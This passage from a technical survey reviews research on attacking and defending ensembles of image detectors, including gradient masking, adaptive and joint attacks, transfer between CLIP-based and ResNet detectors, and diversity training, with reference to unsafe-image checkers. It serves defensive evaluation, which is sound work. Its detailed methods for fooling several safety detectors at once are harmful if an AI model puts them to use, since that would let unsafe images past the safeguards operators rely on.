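By the same numbers, though, an ensemble that rejects an image when any member flags it would have stopped at least 49 percent of the images from an attacker who knew about only one member. At most 51 percent of the images made against Metzen's detector can have fooled all three detectors, and the limit is 43 percent for Gong's and 18 percent for Feinman's. The attacker might do better by altering the images more, since an optimizer that minimizes the change produces images that barely fool their target.

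However, low transfer between members would not have protected the ensemble from a joint attack. Transferred attacks mostly failed on Dbouk and Shanbhag's three networks, but the networks were still vulnerable when the attacker targeted all three at once.

The study covers a narrow range of ensembles. Its three detectors all served one fixed classifier, and two of them used that classifier's inner layers. They detected signs of tampering, whereas an unsafe-image detector classifies what a picture shows. None was independently trained to classify content, and the pictures were tiny. The study refutes the general claim that combining weak defenses is enough, but it does not measure how much distortion an attacker would need to fool, say, both NudeNet and a vision-language judge at once. A later joint attack on three image encoders comes closer to that case.

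### How hidden gradients create false confidence

A detector whose gradient is close to zero, for example because of rounding, can still be easy to fool. PGD makes no progress against it, so the experimenter measures high robust accuracy even though adversarial images exist close to the originals. Random or misleading gradients have the same effect. Researchers call this problem gradient masking.

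Ensembles are prone to gradient masking because merging several outputs adds steps such as voting or rescaling, and gradients may not pass through these steps reliably. An attacker who knows the defense can usually work around the problem:

- If a step blocks the gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smoother one while computing the gradient.
- If a step is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.
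- The attacker can also use a method that needs only the model's scores or decisions.

According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defenses accepted at a single conference relied on hidden gradients. *TriShieldRAG* itself reports a similar pattern in layered text defenses, which failed only under adaptive attack.

By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed a defense also tested some kind of adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed that many of these tests were too weak. They examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences and got around all of them with known techniques. Three were ensembles, and the table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10. The budgets are L∞ limits, and 0.031 is about 8/255.

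| Defense | How the members differ | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Each network sorts the ten classes into two groups in its own way | 57% at ε = 0.031 | Under 5% at ε = 0.031 |
| Ensemble diversity | Training rewards different outputs | 48.4% at ε = 0.01 | 0% at ε = 0.01 |
| EMPIR | Networks compute with different numerical precision | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 |

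The error-correcting ensemble had hidden gradients, and its published accuracy was implausibly high. It reportedly kept nearly 40 percent accuracy at ε = 0.5, a budget that lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform gray. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which gives 10 percent accuracy with ten classes, so the attack had clearly missed adversarial images that exist. Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to a chain of exponential and logarithmic functions in the code, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Accuracy dropped below 20 percent when they removed these functions and used a more stable loss, and below 5 percent when they also aimed for each of the nine wrong labels from five random starting points.

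This result does not rule out the whole approach. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) reports that better-designed ensembles based on error-correcting output codes resist adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles do, and that adversarial training makes them more resistant still. It also notes that most ensemble defenses remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

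The original attack on the diversity ensemble stopped too early, after only 10 steps. Tripling the step size reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 48 to 26 percent, running 250 steps reduced it to 10 percent, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7 percent. A different attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back toward the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average, which reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5 percent. This is about the simplest possible joint attack, and it does not match the voting rule, since an attacker needs only two of the three votes.

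None of these three ensembles used an any-flag rule. Tramèr and colleagues mention a related rule as an exercise for readers, in which the error-correcting ensemble would accept a picture only when all its members agree. They leave open whether this would increase robustness.

Another of the thirteen defenses shows the risk of sharing an encoder. It classified CIFAR-10 pictures using a pre-trained network's features, and a second component rejected pictures with unusual class probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture until its features resembled those of an unaltered picture from another class. This fooled both components every time, without a separate attack on either. An attacker could try the same method on several detectors that share a CLIP embedding.

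Testing an ensemble on transferred images does not solve the problem of hidden gradients. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such a test therefore usually cannot disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50 percent.

### A defense that withstood the standard attacks

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a more elaborate defense and tested it with AutoAttack, a widely used suite of strong attacks. Their ensemble consists mainly of the layers of a single network. They had found that when a picture of a dog is altered so that the last layer classifies it as a car, most earlier layers still classify it as a dog. They therefore trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the results. The network also receives each picture at four resolutions, with random noise and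 shifts.

To combine the layers, they used a rule called CrossMax, which stops any single layer from dominating:

- The rule first subtracts each layer's highest class score from all of that layer's scores, so that every layer's favorite class has a score of 0.
- For each class, it then subtracts the highest score that any layer gave it.
- Finally, it takes the third-highest remaining score for each class and picks the class with the best result.

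Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, at a budget of 8/255. They used their strongest version without adversarial training, which combined three such ensembles. These accuracies matched or exceeded those of the best specialized defenses of the time.

They also tested ten ordinary networks of one kind that they had trained for the same task. Combining the ten by a mean or a median helped against small alterations, but robust accuracy was about zero at the standard budget of 8/255. Combining them with CrossMax kept some accuracy, although the attack had to work through the CrossMax rule itself.

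Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) that much of the defense's apparent robustness came from gradient masking. They first tested the original attack on a network modified so that every image had an adversarial version nearby. The attack found one only 60 percent of the time, so it was too weak to establish robustness.

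One cause was the random noise, which made the loss jump between nearly identical pictures. The other was CrossMax, which made the gradient a poor guide to the nearest adversarial image. To deal with CrossMax, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a plain average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the real defense. To deal with the noise, they averaged the gradient over many random runs. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255 as they added each step. They trained their models with the publicly released code, which is for a weaker version of the defense than the one that scored 72 percent.

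| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version with plain averaging | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more runs and steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

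The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from the switch to plain averaging. Images made without regard to CrossMax worked much better on the full defense than images made against CrossMax directly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if CrossMax provided real robustness. A complicated rule for merging checkers could mislead an operator in the same way, because it can defeat a standard attack and still leave the checkers easy to fool.

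These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version reported a robust accuracy near zero, but its attack had a bug. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, which is plainly visible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake. In the new version, a separate program checks the saved images against the original defense.

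Fort also ran a correctly limited attack on a stronger version of the defense, which used all 54 layers of the network, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20 percent on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the 14 percent reported by Zhang and colleagues, because the models and attacks were different. Even Fort's figure is less than half of the original 48 percent, unless the exact value is 24 percent or higher.

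Fort also objected to the budget. At a lecture, he showed the audience two successfully attacked pictures with a short list of labels, and most people chose the same wrong label as the model. One was a house that the attack had turned into a road. On pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 may sometimes alter what a person sees, and such cases arguably should not count against the defense. Two pictures are too few to tell how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their alterations looked meaningful.

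### An ensemble with no gradients to follow

Decision trees have no useful gradient because their output changes in jumps, so an ensemble that mixes them with neural networks can be impossible to attack with ordinary gradient methods. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested such an ensemble on security data, including records of network traffic, malware and spam. This is the most clearly heterogeneous ensemble among these experiments, although it did not classify images.

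The table gives the share of malicious network traffic that evaded detection. The last two columns are for attacks that need only the detector's decisions. These attacks start from an input that the detector accepts and move it step by step toward the original, while making sure the detector still accepts it.

| Detector | Best gradient attack | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neural network | 99.48% | 65.12% | 76.56% |
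| Ensemble of neural networks | 98.45% | 57.62% | 65.61% |
| Ensemble of trees | Not applicable | 99.74% | 99.74% |
| Mixed ensemble | Not applicable | 96.64% | 96.64% |

The mixed ensemble was immune to every gradient attack, but both decision-based attacks defeated it almost every time. Against these two attacks, it was hardly better than the trees alone and worse than the neural networks alone. Four weaker attacks without gradients succeeded between 50 and 69 percent of the time, so testing with only those would have made the ensemble seem much safer.

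Zhang, Liu and Dong also built an adaptive attack that combines several attack methods and adjusts their weights to suit the target. It succeeded more than half the time against every type of ensemble. They concluded that combining models does not guarantee robustness and that adversarial training helps more, provided it covers several kinds of attack.

The percentages may not carry over to unsafe-image detectors, because each traffic record has only 80 features while a picture has thousands of pixels. Decision-based attacks also need many queries to the target, which a hosted image generator can make difficult. Still, the experiment shows that an operator cannot rely on a lack of gradients for protection.

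### Many weak defenses and the attacker's costs

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argued in *ATHENA* that earlier ensembles had failed because they were too small. Each of their weak defenses is a network trained on images altered in one way, such as rotation, compression or noise removal. They used 22 of these on CIFAR-100 and 72 on MNIST. Against attackers who did not know about the defense, ensembles that mixed different kinds of alteration usually made fewer errors than ensembles built from variations on one kind.

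For the white-box test on CIFAR-100, Meng and colleagues attacked a majority vote of all 22 networks. Their attack picked one network at a time and altered the picture slightly to fool it, stopping when the picture fooled enough networks or the alteration reached a size limit. They measured an alteration's size as its L2 length divided by the picture's. With a limit of 0.05, 7.4 percent of the altered pictures fooled the vote. With a limit of 0.275, 71.8 percent did, and each fooled 18 of the 22 networks on average.

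The stronger attack took 34 seconds per picture, about 170 times as long as an attack that ignored the defense. Meng and colleagues present this slowdown as a benefit of large ensembles. The extra time would matter to an attacker who needs millions of adversarial images, but hardly to one who wants a single picture released. Large ensembles also require more memory from the operator, in proportion to the number of networks.

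The size of the alteration is a more serious obstacle, since an alteration with more than a quarter of the picture's magnitude is easy to see. However, the attack was probably far from the best available. It used FGSM, a single-step method, and followed the gradient of one network at a time instead of seeking a direction that worked against all of them. In a second experiment, Meng and colleagues optimized each picture against several networks together. The attack succeeded more often as the attacker learned about more of the members, without needing larger alterations. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) also used adaptive attacks to test ensembles based on transformed inputs, and found that these ensembles were less robust than expected.

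Meng and colleagues suggested adding a detector for adversarial images, which they adapted from Feinman's code. It caught 89.8 percent of the white-box attacks on MNIST, but their attacker did not try to evade it. In 2017, He and colleagues had already evaded Feinman's detector.

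## Experiments on transfer between models with different architectures, data and encoders

An attacker without access to some members of an ensemble cannot attack them all jointly and must rely on transfer from surrogate models. How much a heterogeneous ensemble helps against this attacker depends on how much differences in architecture, training data or encoder lower the transfer rate. Researchers have studied all three, mostly with ordinary image classifiers and detectors of AI-generated or manipulated images.

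*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that attackers can easily find images that cause some error on other large networks, but that images meant to produce one particular wrong label rarely produce that label on other networks. An output checker only decides whether to release or withhold a picture, so any error on an unsafe picture releases it, which makes checkers easy targets for transfer attacks in this respect.

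### Transformers and convolutional networks

Convolutional networks such as ResNet and Xception analyze a picture with small filters that each cover a few neighboring pixels. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and uses self-attention, a mechanism that relates every patch to every other. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested whether adversarial images transfer between the two designs. They compared three families of networks:

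- vision transformers, pre-trained on a very large photograph collection called ImageNet-21K
- Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are large convolutional networks with the same pre-training
- ResNets, which are conventional convolutional networks without this pre-training

For each pair of networks, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly. They attacked the first network in three ways and recorded the highest share of images from any one attack that also fooled the second. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Each range covers pairs of different networks and leaves out a hybrid of the two designs.

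| Images made against | Fooled transformers | Fooled BiT models | Fooled ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 55.6–88.9% | 42.5–62.0% | 13.0–19.9% |
| BiT models | 4.5–20.3% | 51.4–75.9% | 7.0–9.3% |
| ResNets | 5.0–9.0% | 11.2–22.5% | 83.6–87.2% |

Adversarial images transferred much more often within a model family than between most families, and the rate depended on which family they were made against. Images made against transformers fooled the BiT models about half the time, while images made against BiT models fooled the transformers at most a fifth of the time. An attacker can choose which model to make images against, so an operator who combines the two families should plan for the higher rate.

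Network design explains only part of this pattern. BiT models and ResNets are both convolutional, yet adversarial images rarely transferred between them on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with twice the budget, images made against either of two BiT models of different sizes fooled the other only 25 and 28 percent of the time, while images made against a ResNet-50 fooled the smaller BiT model 55 percent of the time. An operator therefore has to measure the transfer rate between the detectors in use rather than infer it from their architectures.

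None of the networks was robust by itself. The two strongest attacks reduced the accuracy of every one of them to zero.

### The same ensemble with and without access

Mahmood and colleagues then combined a large transformer with a large BiT model and picked one of the two at random to classify each picture. They decided against rejecting every picture on which the models disagreed, because that rule typically rejects many unaltered pictures.

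They first tested the ensemble against two attackers who had no access to the networks' weights. One used RayS, an attack that sends up to 10,000 versions of each picture to the ensemble and uses only the labels it gets back. The ensemble's robust accuracy was 66.5 percentage points higher than a single model's on CIFAR-10, 73 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 points higher on ImageNet. The other attacker had the ensemble label the whole CIFAR-10 training set, trained a transformer on those labels and used it as a surrogate to create adversarial images. The ensemble classified 57 percent of these images correctly, 26.2 points more than a single model. Its accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures was 98.2 percent.

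Some of the gain against RayS may come from the random draw. RayS compares the labels of nearly identical pictures, and the draw can change a label even when the picture stays the same. An attacker who suspected this could submit each version several times.

The result reversed when the attacker had the weights of both networks. Mahmood and colleagues built a joint attack that adds the gradients of the two networks and uses the transformer's attention to parts of the picture. It succeeded 74.0 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4 percent on CIFAR-100 and 91.8 percent on ImageNet.

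On ImageNet, the joint attack on the transformer and the BiT model succeeded on 91.8 percent of images, far more than expected from transfer rates alone. An attack on the transformer could fool it every time, and 26.3 percent of the resulting images also fooled the BiT model. A network drawn at random from the two would therefore err on (100 + 26.3) / 2, or about 63 percent, of those images.

A stricter rule, under which an image must fool both networks to succeed, would have helped only a little. The ensemble draws one network at random, so its failure rate is the average of the two networks' rates. That average is 91.8 percent, so the two rates add up to 183.6 percent, and at least 83.6 percent of the images must have fooled both networks. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives at least 48 percent.

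The attack also needed careful tuning. When Mahmood and colleagues gave both networks equal weight on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 47.5 percent. It fell to 26 percent when they gave the transformer's gradient about 5,000 times the weight of the BiT model's.

They also paired the transformer with a ResNet. Adversarial images transferred much less between these two models than between the transformer and the BiT model, yet this pair was weaker under a joint attack, with a robust accuracy of only 15 percent.

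### Training data and class balance

The experiments on transformers did not vary training data separately from architecture, but Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) varied dataset source, model architecture and class balance one by one in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. They trained 72 networks to distinguish bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. For each task, they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, used three convolutional architectures, and varied the share of the rarer class in the training images from 50 percent down to 20 percent. They then attacked each network and tested the resulting adversarial images on all 24 networks for the same task.

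Architecture affected transfer the most. The attacks worked better when surrogate and target shared an architecture, even if their training images came from different search engines and had a different class balance. Alecci and colleagues describe attacks between different architectures as "almost unsuccessful", even though the experiments allowed fairly visible changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

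The evidence on training data is less direct. Alecci and colleagues tested data source separately by comparing attacks from Bing-trained networks on Google-trained ones with attacks in the opposite direction. Surrogate and target had different training data in both cases, so the comparison shows only that the direction can matter. The networks were also fine-tuned from existing ones, so the Bing and Google images affected only the last stage of training. Two detectors with separate training sets may likewise be similar if they were fine-tuned from the same network.

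Class balance had a clearer effect. When only 20 percent of a target's training images showed men, attacks on pictures of men succeeded whatever the surrogate's class balance, while attacks on pictures of women, the common class, were much harder. Alecci and colleagues warn that malware and hate-speech detectors may have this weakness, because the harmful class is often rare in their training data. An unsafe-image detector trained mostly on safe pictures could have it too.

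Attacks also transferred better when the task was harder. They transferred poorly between networks that distinguished bikes from motorbikes almost perfectly, but well between networks that made more mistakes distinguishing men from women.

Simple alterations such as blurring, added noise or a black square did better than gradient attacks in about a quarter of the comparisons, mostly those between different architectures. Transfer tests should therefore include simple alterations as a baseline, because a detector may fail on a damaged picture without sharing the surrogate's particular weaknesses.

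*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to 240 networks, most of them trained on altered images as well as clean ones. It tested nine versions of this training, some using adversarial images and others using simple noise. In 20.5 percent of the evaluations, the training made the network easier to fool.

Pairs with different architectures accounted for 81 percent of these failures but only two thirds of all pairs, so the training backfired about twice as often across architectures as within one. Differences in data source and class balance had almost no effect on this rate. Most of the failures were small in absolute terms, since 73 percent involved attacks that had originally succeeded at most a fifth of the time. Still, an operator who adversarially trains one detector should test it with images made against other architectures, because the training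 may not help against those images.

Results were very different for deepfake detectors, which look for signs of manipulation in pictures of faces. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested five of them. Some analyze the pixels directly, while others look for patterns in the picture's frequencies, meaning how its brightness varies at fine and coarse scales. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded at a budget of 9/255. One of them, FPBA, was designed for detectors of AI-generated images and alters both pixels and frequencies.

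| Attack | Same detector | Different detector |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| FGSM | 71.7% | 56.5% |
| FPBA | 85.8% | 59.9% |

PGD images transferred between the five detectors about nine times out of ten, so a frequency-based detector may not complement a pixel-based one. All five detectors learned from the same collection of faces, which may explain the high transfer rate. The argument of Ilyas and colleagues would suggest that the detectors rely on the same fragile patterns in that data. Serrano and colleagues did not train any detectors on other data to test this.

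When the attacks were repeated on faces from a second collection, PGD succeeded 66.7 percent of the time across detectors. The detectors were less accurate on that collection, so this figure may include pictures they would have misjudged without an attack.

The effect of adversarial training depended just as much on the choice of pictures. Serrano and colleagues trained each detector on images made with all three attacks against all five detectors. This reduced the average attack success rate across detectors from 68.7 to 6.2 percent on the original collection. On the second collection, the rate was 57.0 percent with this training and 55.8 percent without it.

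### Detectors that share an encoder

An unsafe picture gets past every head that accepts a safe picture if the two have the same embedding, and a near match can also be enough. Suppose a head multiplies the embedding by a list of weights w to get a score, and rejects pictures that score above a threshold. Moving the embedding a distance r changes the score by at most ‖w‖ · r. So if a safe picture scores m below the threshold, every embedding within a distance m / ‖w‖ of its own also passes. With m = 0.4 and ‖w‖ = 2, that distance is 0.2. If several heads accept the safe picture, an unsafe picture gets past them all when its embedding is within the smallest of their distances.

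The encoder can also align the heads' gradients. For example, a made-up encoder might produce embeddings of only two numbers, which feed two heads with the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). These weights are at right angles, so the heads look independent. But if a small change to the pixels moves the first number ten times as far as the second, the heads' gradients at the pixels are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of (100 − 1) / (100 + 1), or 0.98. By the formula for joint attacks given earlier, fooling both heads then takes a pixel change only about half a percent larger than fooling one.

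Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, measured the effect of a shared encoder on seven detectors that judge whether a picture is AI-generated. Three of them use CLIP:

- Ojha's detector puts a linear classifier on CLIP's embedding.
- Koutlis and Papadopoulos's detector also uses CLIP's inner layers.
- Chen's detector uses a training method based on reconstructed images.

Corvi's and Wang's detectors are variants of ResNet-50. Cavia's detector evaluates patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and a second detector by Chen uses ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design.

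Eddoubi and colleagues measured detector quality with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI-generated picture a higher score than a random real one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means that the detector ranks every pair the wrong way round. The table shows the percentage by which each attack reduced AUROC at a budget of 16/255. After a drop of about 50 percent, a nearly perfect detector does about as well as guessing.

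| Images made against | Ojha (CLIP) | Koutlis (CLIP) | Chen (CLIP) | Corvi (ResNet) | Wang (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojha | 100.0% | 92.4% | 95.3% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Koutlis | 77.6% | 93.7% | 89.3% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| Chen | 91.6% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Corvi | 9.9% | 41.4% | 7.5% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Wang | 7.3% | 35.2% | 2.2% | 93.3% | 100.0% |

Attacks on any one of the three CLIP-based detectors badly damaged the other two but barely affected the two ResNet detectors. Attacks on the ResNet detectors had little effect on Ojha's and Chen's detectors but moderately damaged Koutlis and Papadopoulos's.

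The experiment also helps separate the effect of the encoder from that of the training data. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained Ojha's, Corvi's and Wang's detectors on the same collection of images, while the other two in the table kept their developers' original training. Ojha's detector therefore shared its training data with the ResNet detectors and its encoder with the other CLIP detectors. Attacks transferred strongly between Ojha's detector and the other CLIP detectors, but weakly between it and the ResNet detectors. The comparison involves only five detectors, but it suggests that new training images do little to protect a detector if the encoder stays the same.

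Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, found that ordinary attacks transferred poorly between CLIP and an object detector fine-tuned from it, but that an attack designed for both models could defeat both. Fine-tuning CLIP may therefore give an operator some protection against attackers who use the public version, but not against those who account for the fine-tuning.

Using a separately trained encoder doesn't guarantee protection either. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) showed in *X-Transfer Attacks* that a single alteration, added to many different images, can mislead a range of CLIP encoders and the vision-language models built on them. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used one public CLIP model to attack classifiers that other developers had trained for specific tasks, with success rates of up to 85 percent on ImageNet. The attacks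 on single detectors in *RAID* were not designed to transfer, as these two were, which may explain why images made to fool CLIP-based detectors had so little effect on the ResNet detectors there.

### Attackers with many surrogates

In *RAID*, every attack on a single detector left at least one other detector almost unaffected, so an attacker with one surrogate has to guess which family the target belongs to. Eddoubi and colleagues avoided this guess by attacking six detectors at once and testing the images on the seventh. The table compares this pooled attack with the least and most damaging single surrogates at the same 16/255 budget. The figures are again percentage drops in AUROC.

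| Target | Worst single surrogate | Best single surrogate | Six surrogates pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojha (CLIP) | 3.4% | 91.6% | 86.5% |
| Koutlis (CLIP) | 18.5% | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| Chen (CLIP) | 0.6% | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Chen (ConvNeXt) | 5.9% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Corvi (ResNet) | 3.6% | 93.3% | 87.0% |
| Wang (ResNet) | 3.6% | 99.3% | 73.5% |
| Cavia (patches) | 27.8% | 59.4% | 54.7% |

The pooled attack seriously weakened every target detector, but it beat the best single surrogate only once. Its advantage is that the attacker does not need to know which surrogate is best. It probably worked so well because the pool usually contained a detector closely related to the target. For example, the pool used against Corvi's detector included Wang's, and the pool used against one of the three CLIP-based detectors included the other two. Cavia's detector, which had no closely related detector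 in the pool, resisted the attack best.

Eddoubi and colleagues also used all seven detectors as surrogates and tested the images on nine others. Four of these were simple classifiers they had trained on other encoders. Two of the four used versions of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, and their AUROC fell by only 12.6 and 14.7 percent at 16/255. Random noise caused drops of 10 to 16 percent on the original seven detectors, depending on the budget. Much of the drop for the DINOv2 classifiers may therefore have come from the images being disturbed at all, rather than from the attack's specific changes.

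Other developers had trained the remaining five detectors. Three lost 20 to 25 percent, DDA lost 62.9 percent, and OmniAID lost 81.1 percent. OmniAID's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.15, so it usually ranked AI-generated pictures as less suspicious than real ones. An operator could not have predicted this spread from knowing only that none of the five had been in the pool.

The conditions favored the attacker. Lossy compression can weaken an attack, and Eddoubi and colleagues saved the images without it. They do not claim that the alterations are invisible, and at a perturbation budget of 16/255 the changes to the picture's structure are clearly measurable. A budget of 8/255 still reduced OmniAID's AUROC by 63.1 percent.

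The experiment illustrates a general problem with diversity. If an operator builds an ensemble from public detectors, an attacker can download the same ones and attack them jointly. Keeping the selection secret offers limited protection, because an image that fools every public detector also fools any subset of them.

The linear approximation used earlier for joint attacks gives an idea of how much secrecy is worth. Suppose an operator secretly picks three detectors from ten public ones that are all equally hard to fool, and the attacker decides to fool all ten:

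- If the detectors' gradients are orthogonal, the attacker must alter the picture √(10/3), or 1.83, times as much as an attacker who knows the three.
- If each pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of 0.1, the factor is 1.45.
- At a similarity of 0.5, it is 1.10.

Secrecy therefore helps least when the public detectors are similar, as those built on the same encoder are. Attacking a larger pool of detectors also takes more computing, but Eddoubi and colleagues attacked all seven detectors in eight hours on a single graphics processor, and their test set contained 24,000 images.

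A private detector hinders the attacker more, because the attacker cannot download it and has to rely on transfer to fool it, and under the any-flag rule its flag alone is enough to withhold the picture. The benefit depends on how much the detector differs from the models the attacker has. If only its head is private and its encoder is public, the attacker still has most of the model. The operator can avoid this by privately training the encoder on other data.

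### Why a low transfer rate does not limit other attacks

A transfer rate applies to the particular attack, surrogates and budget tested. If a developer tests 1,000 adversarial images and none transfers, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate for that attack is below about 0.3 percent. The test gives no such limit for an attack with a different surrogate or objective, however many images the developer uses.

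A single test can make a detector look much more robust than it is. Images made against Ojha's detector reduced the AUROC of Corvi's detector by 4.2 percent, which alone would suggest that Corvi's detector is nearly immune. With the same budget, the pooled attack reduced it by 87 percent and a direct attack by 100 percent.

Eddoubi and colleagues therefore present failure on *RAID* as proof that a detector is not robust, because the test's images have fooled it, but they do not present success as proof that it is robust.

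Transfer rates for individual pairs of models are also not enough to predict how an any-flag ensemble would perform, because they don't measure how often the same image fools several members. Mahmood and colleagues tested an ensemble that picks a member at random, while Eddoubi, Alecci and Serrano, with their respective colleagues, tested detectors or classifiers one at a time. A test of an any-flag ensemble should count the images that fool every member, and the attack should include a surrogate from each member's family.

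## Ensembles built so that members have different weaknesses

The models in the transfer experiments had usually been trained independently, so any protection depended on how different they happened to be. A developer can also train the members of an ensemble together to differ from one another. Most methods of this kind add a term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The original loss falls as each member classifies more training images correctly, and the added term falls as the members become less alike. The developer's main choice is how to define the difference between members.

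Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 and ensembles of three to eight ResNet-20 networks, which are small convolutional models. The perturbation budgets are L∞ limits with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so 0.03 is about 8/255.

### Different wrong answers

A classifier gives each class a probability. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained the members of an ensemble to divide probability differently among the wrong classes. For a picture of a dog, every member should give "dog" the highest probability, but one might spread the rest over cars, frogs and ships, and another over planes, trucks and cats. An alteration that pushes the first member toward "frog" should then have less effect on the second.

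Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), takes each member's probabilities for the wrong classes as a vector and scales it to length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix M, and the diversity of the ensemble is

D = det(MᵀM).

D equals 1 if the vectors are all at right angles and 0 if any two are the same. Training minimizes

(sum of the members' losses) − αH − β log D,

where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which grows as the ensemble spreads its probability more evenly. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term has no effect without the entropy term. The members could otherwise put all their probability on the correct class and leave nothing to spread over the others.

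ADP cannot work for a checker that only chooses between "safe" and "unsafe". Such a checker has only one wrong answer for each picture, so every member's scaled vector is the single number 1, and D is zero whatever the members predict. The method needs at least as many wrong classes as members, so an ensemble of three must sort pictures into four or more categories.

Pang and colleagues attacked the whole ensemble with 10 steps of PGD. At a budget of 0.01, ADP raised the accuracy of three networks on CIFAR-10 from 23.4 to 48.4 percent, and at 0.02 from 6.6 to 30.4 percent. Accuracy on unattacked pictures did not fall. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, from 11.7 to 18.3 percent at 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues later reduced the ADP ensemble's accuracy to zero at 0.01, so the apparent gain on CIFAR-10 came from a weak attack.

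### Different gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalized similar gradients directly. If gₐ and g_b are the gradients of two members' losses with respect to the picture, their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of members. This is a smooth approximation of the highest cosine similarity between any two members, so training works hardest on the most similar pairs. Kariyappa and Qureshi added half of this value to the members' average loss.

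The attacker knew the architectures and the training data but not the weights, and trained a surrogate ensemble of five networks to match the target's five. The table shows the ensemble's lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 across five transferred attacks. The mixed ensemble combined two ResNets of different depths with three simpler convolutional networks. The adversarial training used images made against a separate, fixed network.

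| Ensemble | Added training | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-20 | None | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| Five ResNet-20 | GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Five ResNet-20 | Adversarial | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Five ResNet-20 | Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |
| Mixed architectures | None | 89.7% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| Mixed architectures | GAL | 88.2% | 42.4% | 7.1% |
| Mixed architectures | Adversarial | 87.4% | 66.9% | 27.9% |
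| Mixed architectures | Both | 86.4% | 69.2% | 39.7% |

Mixing architectures alone barely helped, because the attacker's surrogates used the same mix. GAL helped a great deal at the smaller budget, but most of the benefit disappeared when the budget tripled. Adversarial training alone did better than GAL alone in every comparison under attack.

Kariyappa and Qureshi did not test against an attacker who had the members' weights, so their results don't measure robustness to a joint attack.

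### Training each member on the others' weaknesses

DVERGE, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, builds on the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely on fragile patterns that people do not notice. It finds the patterns that fool one member and trains the other members to ignore them:

- The program picks two training pictures at random, for example a dog and a ship.
- It alters the ship slightly until one inner layer of member A responds almost as it does to the dog. A person still sees a ship, but member A tends to see a dog.
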